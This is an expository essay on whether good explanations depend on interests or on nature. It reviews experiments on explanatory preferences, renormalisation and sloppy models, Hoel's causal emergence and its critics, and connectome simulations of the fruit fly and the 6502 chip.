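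In the second experiment, with 496 participants, the questions stated the contrast class, such as why a refrigerator gets colder when its contents are close to spoiling, rather than staying the same. Participants imagined that they worked in a museum. Those whose job was to find out how things come about gave mechanistic explanations an average rating of 7.29 and teleological explanations 6.90. Those whose job was to identify functions gave mechanistic explanations 6.19 and teleological explanations 7.52.

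A change in the contrast class therefore can't account for the result. But the task may have changed what van Fraassen calls the relevance relation, because someone whose job is to identify functions may take "why" as a request for a function. Vasilyeva and colleagues accept that more traditional theories could accommodate their findings, for instance if the task affects only which part of a complete explanation people choose.

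A third experiment, with 246 participants, tested whether drawing attention to causes or functions had the same effect as showing that they were useful for making predictions. Mechanistic explanations averaged 7.97 when causes were the useful clue and 6.78 when functions were. Drawing attention to causes or functions had no significant effect. However, teleological explanations did not score higher when functions were useful, and the difference between the effects of usefulness and attention was not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

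These experiments compared kinds of explanation rather than amounts of detail. *Building compressed causal models of the world* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2024) reports six experiments that studied detail directly. In the first, 450 participants read about an invented kind of insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, 70 per cent of Bricofly larvae developed blue wings in a warm, dry tank, and 1 per cent did in a cold one. For a warm, humid tank, different participants were given figures of 70, 85 or 98 per cent. The other versions had the same structure. Participants then rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary.

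When the extra factor (humidity, in the insect version) made no difference, 36 per cent of participants rated the shorter claim, such as "a warm tank causes blue wings", above the one that also mentioned that factor. This fell to 21 per cent when the rate of blue wings in humid tanks, or its equivalent in other versions, was 85 per cent, and to 10 per cent when it was 98 per cent. A second experiment, with 483 participants, lowered the rate in warm, dry tanks to 55 per cent. As the rate in humid tanks rose from 55 to 85 to 98 per cent, the share who preferred the shorter claim fell from 39 to 10 to 2 per cent. Kinney and Lombrozo (2023), in *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation*, had already reported three studies with 1,391 participants, the same total as in the first three experiments of the later paper.

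The fourth experiment resembles the case of the doctor and the insurer. Participants chose either medicines for a pharmacy or training programmes for new employees. In the pharmacy version, an ingredient called Type-1 Reptol relieved headaches in 85 or 98 per cent of patients, Type-2 Reptol in 70 per cent, and two types of another ingredient in 1 per cent. Some participants had to stock every medicine that worked for at least half of patients, so the type of Reptol made no difference to what they stocked. For others the threshold was 80 per cent, so they had to stock Type-1 and reject Type-2. The training version worked the same way.

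Participants with the 80 per cent threshold rated detailed claims, such as "Type-1 Reptol reduces headaches", well above shorter ones, such as "Reptol reduces headaches". Those with the lower threshold saw the same evidence but rated the two kinds of claim about equally. This only partly fits Kinney's rule, because the lower-threshold group did not prefer the claim without the worthless detail. Changing the threshold mostly affected ratings of the shorter claim. The analysis covered 372 people and excluded 408 who had failed comprehension checks, but the pattern was similar when Kinney and Lombrozo included everyone.

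Communication might account for some of these results, since people who write a summary for a colleague try to leave out useless details. In the fifth experiment, 400 participants described in their own words what they had learned, and those with the higher threshold more often distinguished the types. In the sixth, 202 people played a game in which they could buy one of two cards about remedies. One card showed only that mushrooms were stronger than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. When both cards cost 100 coins, a large majority bought the full ranking. When the ranking cost 120, many more chose the short card, especially if the remedies it grouped together had similar strengths. Another version of the game confirmed the effect of price, but not the effect of how much information the short card left out.

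The card game fits the reductionist's view fairly well, since most people took the detail when they gave up nothing to get it. It is less clear what the experiments show about how people represent causes. Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing causal stories*, contrast two accounts of how people learn to predict events. In one, people build causal models that focus on what matters for their goals. In the other, they learn simple links between features and outcomes. Someone who remembers "stock anything with Reptol" might have a simplified causal model or just have learned a rule.

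### When irrelevant detail appeals

People also like lower-level detail that doesn't help. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) asked 322 people to judge explanations of psychological findings, and some of the explanations included irrelevant information about the brain. People found the explanations that mentioned the brain more satisfying. They also preferred longer explanations, but length explained only part of the effect of neuroscience.

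In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Deena Weisberg and Jordan Taylor reported that the effect extends to other sciences. Ammerman, in an article for the University of Pennsylvania, describes it as a preference for information from more reductive fields, even when that information is irrelevant. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) gives the example of explaining a biological phenomenon by mentioning chemistry. People like lower-level information even when it adds nothing to the argument, which is a reason not to treat their preference as evidence for reductionism.

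The preference for detail may also depend on whether people are explaining a single event or a general pattern. Kinney and Lombrozo cite work by Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues, who found that people favour concrete explanations of particular events even when the added details don't help predict the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo's own experiments were about general claims, such as "Reptol reduces headaches", so it would be risky to apply their results to the depositor's withdrawal, which is a single event.

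### From judgements to explanations

According to *Non-philosophers' Judgements of Metaphysical Explanations are Context-Sensitive*, many philosophers have concluded that causal explanation itself depends on context because judgements about it have been found to. That inference needs an argument. If a preference for task-relevant explanations shows that they are better, it is unclear why a preference for explanations with irrelevant neuroscience doesn't show that the neuroscience improves them.

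A pragmatist can answer that the preference in the museum experiment helps people, because they favoured information that would help with their job, while the preference for irrelevant neuroscience doesn't, because the neuroscience supported no useful inference. Woodward's general approach gives this answer some support. He thinks that evolution and learning have made people good at causal reasoning, so data on how they reason can help us work out how they should. But the pragmatist's answer assumes that usefulness is the right standard for judging explanations, which opponents of pragmatism deny.

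Usefulness isn't enough to make something an explanation. Suppose a blood test shows with certainty whether a patient has recovered. The test is worth 0.475 to both the doctor and the insurer, more than any information about the dose, but its result doesn't explain why anyone recovered. Kinney's proposal avoids this problem because it ranks only explanations that cite causes. Value determines how finely to describe a cause, but not what counts as a cause.

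Even this more limited role is open to question. If the doctor's loss for discharging an unrecovered patient rises from 1 to 5, "low or high" is worth only 0.05 to her, and the exact dose is worth 0.10. On Kinney's account, the coarse explanation of why patients recover is now worse for her, although nothing about the drug has changed. It seems more natural to say that she now needs to know more before she acts. Also, once she knows a patient has recovered, knowing the dose is worth nothing to her decision about that patient, but she can still ask why the patient recovered. The proposal therefore works better for general explanations that people will use in later cases.

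Someone with no decision to make is an even harder case for Kinney's rule. If a retired chemist reads about the drug out of curiosity, no detail about the dose will change what he does. Taken literally, the rule implies that the best explanation for him contains no information. When a reader of Kinney's article raised the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake, Kinney replied that such research is extremely worthwhile, and that he was trying to explain only why people sometimes prefer less detail.

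Kinney and Lombrozo include curiosity by imagining a person whose only action is to state a probability for each possible effect. The payoff is log₂[a(e)/p(e)], where a(e) is the probability the person stated for the effect that occurred and p(e) is its probability before the person learned anything about the cause. The person does best by stating the true probabilities given what they know about the cause. The value of information about the cause then equals its mutual information with the effect. With this payoff, the chemist would gain 0.007 bits from learning the exact dose rather than just whether it was high.

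A pragmatist can conclude that mutual information still depends on interests, because it measures what matters to someone who wants accurate predictions. An opponent can reply that explanation is supposed to serve our interest in knowing what an effect depends on, and that discharging patients and selling insurance are further uses of that knowledge. Gebharter and Eronen (2023) make a similar distinction in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*. They say almost everyone accepts that higher-level explanations have practical advantages, such as being easier to compute, and ask whether such explanations are ever better in other ways.

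Defenders of the moderate view, that interests determine the question and facts about the world determine how good each answer is, can also explain the disagreement between the doctor and the insurer. The doctor needs to know whether the chance of recovery is above 0.5, and the insurer needs to know whether it is above 0.875. But anyone can ask why a patient's chance is above 0.875 rather than below it, and "because the dose was 30 mg" is a good answer even for the doctor. "Because the dose was high" likewise explains, even to the insurer, why the chance is above 0.5. Both questions mention only facts about the patient and the drug, not anyone's purpose. Such questions are available whenever payoffs depend only on the action and on whether the patient recovers, because each action is then best for a particular range of chances, and people can ask why the chance falls in that range.

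## Does nature itself mark out levels?

The doctor and the insurer group the same four doses differently because they face different decisions. Physicists group the states of a gas by temperature, and that grouping doesn't seem to depend on what anyone has to decide. If the world itself makes some coarse descriptions better than others, the choice of level need not depend only on people's interests.

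### Temperature

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Suppose a partition divides an insulated box in half, with equal amounts of air at 20 °C on one side and 40 °C on the other. When someone removes the partition, the air settles at 30 °C. This happens for nearly every arrangement of molecules that starts at those two temperatures, so anyone who knows them can predict the final temperature without knowing anything else about the molecules.

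Most groupings don't work like this. We could divide the states of the box into those with an even number of molecules in the left half and those with an odd number. Whether the number is even supervenes on the detailed state, just as temperature does. But knowing whether it is even at one moment doesn't help us predict whether it will be even a second later.

Let f(s) be the group that contains the detailed state s, and let s′ be the state that follows s. A grouping predicts its own future if f(s′) = f(t′) whenever f(s) = f(t). This is Woodward's irrelevance test with the later group as the effect, so nobody has to choose a separate effect to explain. Temperature comes very close to passing, and the even-odd grouping fails badly. As with the pigeon, the test doesn't pick out one level, because the finest description passes it and so does the useless one that puts every state in the same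 group.

Temperature only comes close, because there are rare exceptions, such as arrangements in which the fast molecules all happen to be heading for one corner. Calling them rare requires some way of measuring how large a set of states is. Physicists use volume in the space of positions and momenta, partly because the laws of motion keep the volume of a set of states the same as those states change over time. So the laws give a reason to measure sets of states this way, whatever anyone wants to know about the gas.

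### Why fluids and magnets behave alike

When water and steam share a strong sealed vessel, heating makes the water less dense and the steam denser, until the difference disappears at about 374 °C. Just below this critical temperature, T_c, the difference in density is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, where β, called a critical exponent, is about 0.33. Coming eight times closer to T_c therefore roughly halves the difference. A magnet also loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. In a uniaxial magnet, whose atoms can point only one way or the other along a single axis, the magnetisation shrinks with the same exponent as the density difference in water. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) points out that the two materials consist of different atoms that obey different force laws.

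Physicists explain the match by renormalisation, which means coarse-graining a system repeatedly and working out how its rules change each time. They usually start with the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that each point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. According to *Idealizations and analogies* (2021), this model contradicts what physicists later learned about the quantum origin of magnetism, but it gives the right exponents.

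The calculation is easiest for a single row of spins. Let K be the strength of the tendency to agree, divided by the temperature.

1. Ignore every second spin, by adding together the probabilities of all arrangements that differ only in those spins.
2. Find the strength K′ that would give the remaining spins exactly these probabilities if they were neighbours. For a row, the answer is tanh K′ = (tanh K)².
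3. Shrink the picture so that the remaining spins are as close together as the original ones were, and start again with K′ in place of K.

If K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. From far enough away, the spins look independent. The same is true for any starting value, so a row of spins never becomes a magnet above absolute zero.

In two or three dimensions, ignoring some spins creates new links between spins that were not neighbours, so physicists have to track a list of link strengths. At the critical temperature, repeating the steps brings the list to a fixed point, where further repetition changes nothing. Near that point, most differences between materials shrink with each repetition. For an Ising magnet, only differences in the distance from the critical temperature and in the strength of any outside magnetic field grow. Materials with very different atoms therefore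 arrive at the same fixed point, which determines the exponents. A fluid can arrive there too, because we can treat it as a grid of small cells, where "up" means a cell contains a molecule and "down" means it is empty.

According to *Real Space Renormalization Group Techniques and Applications*, when forces have a short range, the fixed point a material reaches depends only on the number of dimensions of space and the number of components of the order parameter. The order parameter is the quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other. Density difference and magnetisation along one axis each have one component. In a magnet whose atoms can point in any direction, magnetisation has three components, and β is about 0.37.

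Robert Batterman draws an antireductionist lesson from this. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* reports his view that explaining the shared exponents requires mathematical operations that no finite lower-level description supplies. The fixed point strictly applies only to an infinite system, whereas a vessel of water is finite. Jansson notes that some people take this mismatch as evidence that nobody has explained phase transitions reductively.

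Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, see no such threat, because they regard the shared exponents as a case of multiple realisation and agree with Sober that multiple realisation is compatible with reduction. The companion paper *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) adds that older methods had already achieved partial success with the exponents. For example, a much simpler theory that replaces each atom's neighbours with their average gives the same β for fluids and magnets, although its value of 0.5 is wrong.

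The reductionist reading seems right about where the explanation comes from. Each renormalisation step starts with probabilities for the detailed states, and the infinite system is a very good approximation to a large finite one. But the calculation also shows that most microscopic differences have no effect on the exponents, and it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Those differences do affect other properties, such as the critical temperature. Carbon dioxide has the same exponents as water, but its critical temperature is 31 °C, while water's is 374 °C, and we need to know about the molecules to explain why.

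### Decoherence

Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a superposition of two places. Experimenters detect this through interference, in which the two possibilities reinforce or cancel each other. A grain of dust in air shows no interference because air molecules bounce off it differently depending on where it is. In far less than a billionth of a second, they carry a record of its position. After that, interference would show up only in a measurement on the grain and all those molecules together, which nobody can make. Physicists call this decoherence.

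Decoherence favours descriptions in terms of position, because the forces between objects depend on where the objects are. So we can describe the depositor's walk to the bank by ordinary positions and speeds, although a full list of her amplitudes would be far too long to write down. Decoherence doesn't explain why a measurement has one particular outcome. To apply it, someone also has to divide the world into an object and its surroundings. Given that division, the molecules destroy the interference whether or not anyone is interested in the grain.

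### Parameters that hardly matter

Temperature groups the states of one gas. We can also group different sets of microscopic rules that lead to the same large-scale behaviour, and *Invariance before structure* (2026) treats the two as separate kinds of compression. According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), research on grouping rules began as a practical exercise in fitting models to data. Researchers found that many models have dozens of parameters but their predictions depend on only a few "stiff" combinations of them. They call such models sloppy.

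Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied how this comes about in a simple model of diffusion. Particles start at one site on a line, and at each step a particle stays put or hops to one of its six nearest sites. The model has seven parameters, one probability for each option. If we change the parameters by small amounts δθ, the formula

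ds² = Σ g_μν δθ_μ δθ_ν

measures how easily an observer could tell the changed model from the original. The table of numbers g is called the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and its eigenvalues show how much each combination affects what the observer sees.

After one step, all seven parameters matter equally, because the share of particles at each site equals one of the probabilities. After several steps, the eigenvalues differ by many orders of magnitude. The stiffest combination of parameters sets the rate at which the total number of particles changes. The next sets their average drift, the one after that sets how fast they spread out, and the rest set finer features of the distribution's shape.

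In one model, the particles choose among the seven options with equal probability. In a second model, they stay put, hop one site either way or hop three sites either way, each with probability 1/5, and never hop two. The models are easy to tell apart after one step, because only the first puts any particles two sites from the start. But the average squared distance moved per step is 4 in both models. After 100 steps, both give a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(100 × 4) = 20 sites, and the heights of the two curves at the centre differ by less than one part in a thousand. Machta and colleagues observe that, for the same reason, nobody can work out the bond angle of a water molecule by measuring diffusion, or needs to know the angle to predict diffusion.

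An Ising model with 13 parameters, on a 64 by 64 grid of spins at its critical temperature, gave a similar result. As the observer saw fewer of the spins, most combinations of parameters came to matter less. The two that stayed important were the external magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature, the same two that renormalisation picks out.

Models of radioactive decay, of a neural network and of chemical signalling in cells have similar hierarchies. In these models, measuring the least important combinations can take more than ten billion times as much data as measuring the most important one. In physics, renormalisation explains where the hierarchy comes from. Machta and colleagues admit that many other fields have no such systematic method, because their models don't have one scale for the parts and a much larger one for what people observe.

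However, the diffusion model is not sloppy for someone who observes every step, nor is the Ising model for someone who observes every spin. Machta and colleagues add that nobody should expect a hierarchy in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) states more generally that there is no natural measure of the distance between two parameter settings until someone specifies what to observe.

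So our interests do affect which observable we choose. We are large and slow compared with molecules, and we mostly ask about large, slow things. A creature the size of a molecule might care much more about single hops. But if it asked where the particles would be after 100 steps, it would get the same answer as we do, and the same few combinations of parameters would explain it. Its interests would affect which question it asked, as everyone in the dispute accepts, but not which details mattered to the answer.

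### Real patterns

In 1991 the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that a pattern is real if it allows a description of some data that is shorter than a full list of them. This test applies well beyond physics. His illustrations included striped pictures with varying amounts of noise.

A grid of 100 by 100 squares has ten stripes, alternately black and white. Recording each square separately takes 10,000 bits. If a printer has flipped 1 per cent of the squares at random, describing the stripes and efficiently listing the exceptions takes only a little over 800 bits. If it has flipped 10 per cent, this takes about 4,700 bits. If each square had an even chance of being flipped, mentioning the stripes saves nothing, so by Dennett's test they are no longer there.

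Dennett used this idea to defend beliefs and desires. Someone who predicts that a frightened depositor will withdraw her money is sometimes wrong, but the prediction takes only a few words, while a list of her atoms would be too long for any library to hold. He accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, such as a simple one with many exceptions and a complicated one with few. If both predict well enough to be useful, he thought there might be no further fact about which is right. His view therefore counts many patterns as real but does not rank them.

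A past record may be easy to compress by luck. If a lottery's last twenty winning numbers alternated between odd and even, we could describe that feature briefly, but it wouldn't help us predict the next draw. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore add that a real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about further cases. *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst 2020) quotes their definition, which also requires that some feature of the system be impossible to track without the pattern from at least one physically possible perspective. The perspective doesn't have to be human, so on this definition a pattern could be real even if it didn't interest us. But Dewhurst also cites Andersen, who defends the objectivity of patterns while conceding that different goals can lead to different ways of dividing the world into them.

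Another difficulty is that the shortest description is sometimes the lowest-level one. Dennett discussed the Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's current state and the number of its eight neighbours that are on determine its state at the next step. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, moves diagonally by one cell every four steps. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be after 4,000 steps without working through them all. But the rules take only a few lines, so the rules and the starting position already give a very short and perfectly accurate description of the whole history. Talking about gliders doesn't shorten that description. It saves calculation, which is a great advantage for us but not for a being that can calculate without effort.

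Jansma and Hoel (2025) raise a related objection in *Engineering Emergence*. They say that if a coarse description is only a successful compression, it may serve the observer's convenience and have no causal relevance. They want a measure of what the description adds to the causal account.

### Seven restless states and one that stays put

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, had already proposed such a measure, called effective information. It applies to a system with n states and a fixed probability of moving from each to any other. An experimenter puts the system into each state equally often and records the next state. Effective information is the causal mutual information between the two:

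EI = (1/n) Σ p(e | do(c)) · log₂[p(e | do(c)) / p(e)],

where p(e) is the average probability of the next state e over all the interventions. The score is highest, at log₂ n bits, when every state always leads to a next state of its own. It is lower if the system moves at random or if several states lead to the same one.

Hoel's simplest case has eight states. The system moves from any of the first seven to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7, and it never leaves the eighth. If the experimenter uses all eight starting states equally often, each state is the next state 1/8 of the time. Each of the first seven starting states then contributes log₂[(1/7)/(1/8)] = 0.193 bits, and the eighth contributes log₂[1/(1/8)] = 3 bits. The average is (7 × 0.193 + 3)/8 = 0.54 bits.

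A coarser description puts the first seven states in one group and the eighth in another. Each group always leads to itself. If the experimenter uses the two groups equally often, each contributes log₂[1/(1/2)] = 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. The coarse description supervenes on the detailed one but scores higher. Hoel calls this causal emergence.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the result comes entirely from a change in the weights. The eighth state gets 1/8 of the interventions in the detailed experiment but half in the grouped one, where the other seven get 1/14 each. With the grouped experiment's weights, the detailed description also scores 1 bit, because each of the first seven states contributes log₂[(1/7)/(1/14)] = 1 bit and the eighth contributes log₂[1/(1/2)] = 1 bit. If the groups instead get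 their weights from the detailed experiment, 7/8 and 1/8, the coarse description scores only 0.54 bits.

| How often the experimenter uses each starting state | Detailed description | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| All eight states equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| The two groups equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compared the top left figure with the bottom right one. There can never be a gain within either row, because extra detail never lowers mutual information, as the drug doses showed.

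Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence*, an article in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, that matching the weights leads to absurdities. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of microscopic states that make up each, which would mean counting the atoms in the switch, whereas a sensible experimenter would just try both positions equally often.

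That is a good reason to choose equal weights when testing a switch, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. An experimenter who tried both positions equally often and also recorded every atom would learn at least as much as one who recorded only the position. The gain from 0.54 bits to 1 shows that the second experiment is more informative than the first, not that the coarse description is more informative about either. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) reports gains under many other measures and weightings, but concedes that there is no gain in overall effective information when states are weighted by how often they actually occur.

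### Further criticisms

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that maximising effective information can merge states with different effects. They give an example with three states:

| Starting state | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 2 next | Chance of 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The detailed description scores 0.6787 bits. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.6788, so Hoel's rule merges them. The merged state then has a 0.15 chance of leading to state 3, a chance that neither state 1 nor state 2 has. Eberhardt and Lee compare this with total cholesterol. If two kinds of cholesterol affect the heart differently, raising the total has no definite effect, because the result depends on which kind went up. Hoel gets a definite answer by averaging over the detailed states with equal weights, but nothing in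 the system requires those weights.

Their other main objection is that the groups Hoel's rule produces can depend on how often the investigator checks the system. For a different system with three states, the rule merges the first two if the investigator checks at every step, and merges none if they check at every second step. We would not expect this if nature marked out the groups.

Eberhardt and Lee prefer to group causes and effects separately. To predict exactly where a football will cross the goal line, someone may need a precise description of the kick. A goalkeeper who only has to choose between left and right can use a much coarser one. On this approach, how finely we describe the effect determines how coarsely we may describe the cause, and good causal descriptions can exist at many scales because effects exist at many scales. This fits what Machta and colleagues found about observables,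 and it doesn't require weighting the interventions.

Dewhurst grants that Hoel has found a useful way to tell when a coarse description is more informative, but denies that it reveals any extra causal power. Any intervention on a group of detailed states is also an intervention on those states, and describing the system differently doesn't change it.

### Hoel's revision

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaces effective information with two simpler ideas, sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect would not have happened without it. For example, a room's temperature is necessary for a thermostat to read 20 °C, but the exact arrangement of the air molecules is not, because many other arrangements would give the same reading.

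Hoel scores a whole description by its determinism minus its degeneracy. Determinism is high when each state has few possible successors, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successors. The new score equals the old score divided by that score's maximum, log₂ n. For the eight states, the detailed description now scores 0.54/3 = 0.18 and the two groups score 1.

The revision answers Aaronson's objection in one respect. As Hoel says, the grouped description can score higher than the detailed one even when the weights match. If the experimenter uses all eight states equally often, the detailed description scores 0.18 and the grouped one 0.54. If the experimenter uses the two groups equally often, the scores are 0.33 and 1.

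But it does so because of the division by log₂ n, which is 3 for eight states and 1 for two. The detailed description still carries at least as much information, and scores lower because it uses more states. The new score can even rise for a grouping that lowers the old one. In Eberhardt and Lee's second system, checked at every second step, merging two states lowers effective information from 0.0524 bits to 0.0488 but raises the new score from 0.033 to 0.049. Penalising extra states is reasonable for people with limited memory, as is Kinney's rule against worthless detail. A reductionist can ask why a being without such limits should accept the penalty.

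Eberhardt and Lee had also complained that the original theory picked out only one scale beyond the microscopic. In the new version many scales can contribute, and the theory credits each with the amount by which it outscores every finer description below it. Jansma and Hoel calculate this for all possible groupings, of which there are 4,140 for a system with eight states. They call most of these groupings "junk". In one system with six states, the detailed description scores 0.63, an arbitrary grouping into three scores 0.13 and a well-chosen one scores 0.84. In another, with five states, only five of the 52 possible descriptions contribute anything. The one that contributes most has one group for the starting state, one for the two states the system cycles between and one for the two where it ends up. Given the score, the system determines which few groupings stand out. But Jansma and Hoel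 do not require a grouping to preserve the detailed dynamics, so a grouping in the revised theory can merge states that have different effects.

Hoel acknowledges that emergence disappears if each detailed state leads with certainty to a different next state. The detailed description then has the top score of 1, which no grouping can beat. Classical mechanics works this way for an isolated system, and so does the Schrödinger equation. Hoel answers that a model free of uncertainty would have to cover the entire universe, and since nobody could intervene on such a model from outside, it would contain no causes at any scale. For anything smaller, such as the depositor on Friday morning, outside influences make the detailed description noisy, and a coarser one can score higher. The amount of noise then depends partly on where the investigator draws the system's boundary.

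## Does knowing the parts replace explanations of minds and societies?

Nobody can follow every ion in a depositor, but researchers now have complete maps of some simpler systems, down to each switch or cell. They can use these maps to see how much knowing the parts explains.

### A chip with no secrets

The MOS 6502 is a 1970s processor that ran early home computers, and an almost identical version ran Atari's games console. The Visual6502 team removed the casing from a chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) are connected. A simulation based on their map can run the original games, and it shows the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the simulation to test standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers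 already understand.

Engineers explain the chip as a device that repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two one-byte stores called registers. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead an investigator to this explanation.

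In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed transistors from a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors only help with simple operations, such as addition, that any game might use, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

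The other methods also found real regularities without revealing how the chip works.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong links for a few transistors | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
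| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those of brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the test missed for Pitfall |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns track the chip's clock and its read-write signal | These signals say little about how it processes information |

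*Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, questions whether we should expect any transistor to be specific to one game, since the chip's designers assigned none of them to particular programs. This is a fair criticism of the lesion experiment. The screen shows Donkey Kong rather than Space Invaders because someone inserted a different cartridge, and no study of the chip alone could reveal that. Jonas and Kording accept part of this criticism. They simulated only the start of each game, and they think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also warn against generalising from processors to brains, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on them.

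A reductionist can reply that the map of transistors was complete, since the simulation ran every game, and that people only lacked a way to get from the map to registers and adders. That is true, but the engineers' explanation has an advantage that doesn't depend on our limitations. If someone replaced the adder with a different arrangement of gates that gave the same sums just as fast, the games would run exactly as before. Once we fix the adder's outputs and their timing, the gates inside it are irrelevant to the game, in Woodward's sense. A record of every transistor during one game doesn't include that fact.

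### The fly's wiring diagram

The nearest equivalent in biology is a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the synapses that connect them. In 2024, a consortium published one with 139,255 neurons for the brain of an adult female fruit fly, according to 许 (2026) in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons built from this wiring. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires if it reaches −45. When a neuron fires, its synapses raise or lower the voltage of the neurons they connect to, and the effect fades within milliseconds. With the settings used, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The researchers were free to choose only one number, the strength of a single synapse. They took the others from the map or from earlier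 work on flies.

In the simulation, stimulating the neurons that taste sugar made the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fire in every run. With the strengths of the connections shuffled, it fired in 1 of 100 runs. The simulation also predicted that a group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction to low salt, would inhibit feeding. Experiments on real flies confirmed this.

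Overall, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions tested were correct. This figure is high partly because 106 of the predictions were about whether activating a type of cell would lift the proboscis, and most types don't. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 92 of the 106, while the model was right about 101. Of the other predictions, 84 per cent were correct. Some of the model's errors involved inhibitory neurons. Every simulated neuron is silent until something stimulates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

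In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) kept the same settings for a map of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, and connected it to a simulated body. In nine arenas with walls, the simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When they rewired the network, keeping the number and sign of each neuron's connections but changing its partners, the fly reached 18 per cent. They also replayed the leg commands from earlier runs without sensory feedback, starting the fly in a slightly different direction. It then reached about 2 per cent of the sources in an arena, so the behaviour depends on the fly's surroundings as well as its wiring.

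However, a rule that Minnick and colleagues wrote by hand, not the network, determined which way the fly turned. The rule compares the odour on the left and right and multiplies the difference by a "valence", a single number that compares the activity of neurons favouring approach with that of neurons favouring avoidance. Both groups of neurons receive their input from the mushroom body, a region involved in learning. When the researchers disabled the mushroom body, the fly reached none of the three sources in a test arena. When they then fixed the valence at 1.44, close to its normal value, the fly reached all three again.

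For this behaviour, one number, the odour's valence, could largely replace the details of thousands of neurons, partly because the rule lets the mushroom body influence turns towards an odour only through that valence. Fixing the number in the rewired fly restored most of its ability to approach odours, but its leg motor neurons still fired at about two-thirds of their normal rate.

### What the wiring leaves out

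The simulation also shows where a cell-level map is not detailed enough. Of 15 pathways with known functions, only seven behaved as they should when Minnick and colleagues stimulated them outside the body. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate its motor neuron because the map does not record the electrical connections between the two. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand. In real flies, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, but in the simulation it activated 68 per cent. To get a realistic figure, the researchers had to reduce the strength of one class of synapse to 0.15 of its original value, and they knew the target only from recordings of real flies.

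This difficulty is general. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* compares simulated networks that have the same wiring but different cell properties, and finds that the wiring often doesn't determine how a network behaves. A summary of the work on World Wide (2024) adds that recordings from a small number of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

Knowing what a circuit is for can also help fill in missing details. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, researchers gave the correct wiring to networks whose other properties were random. These networks correctly predicted which cells respond to light and which to dark, but were poor at predicting which direction of motion each cell responds to most. The predictions became accurate when the researchers adjusted the unknown properties until the networks could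 detect motion. So they needed to know what the system computes, which is Marr's top level, to get the details of the cells right.

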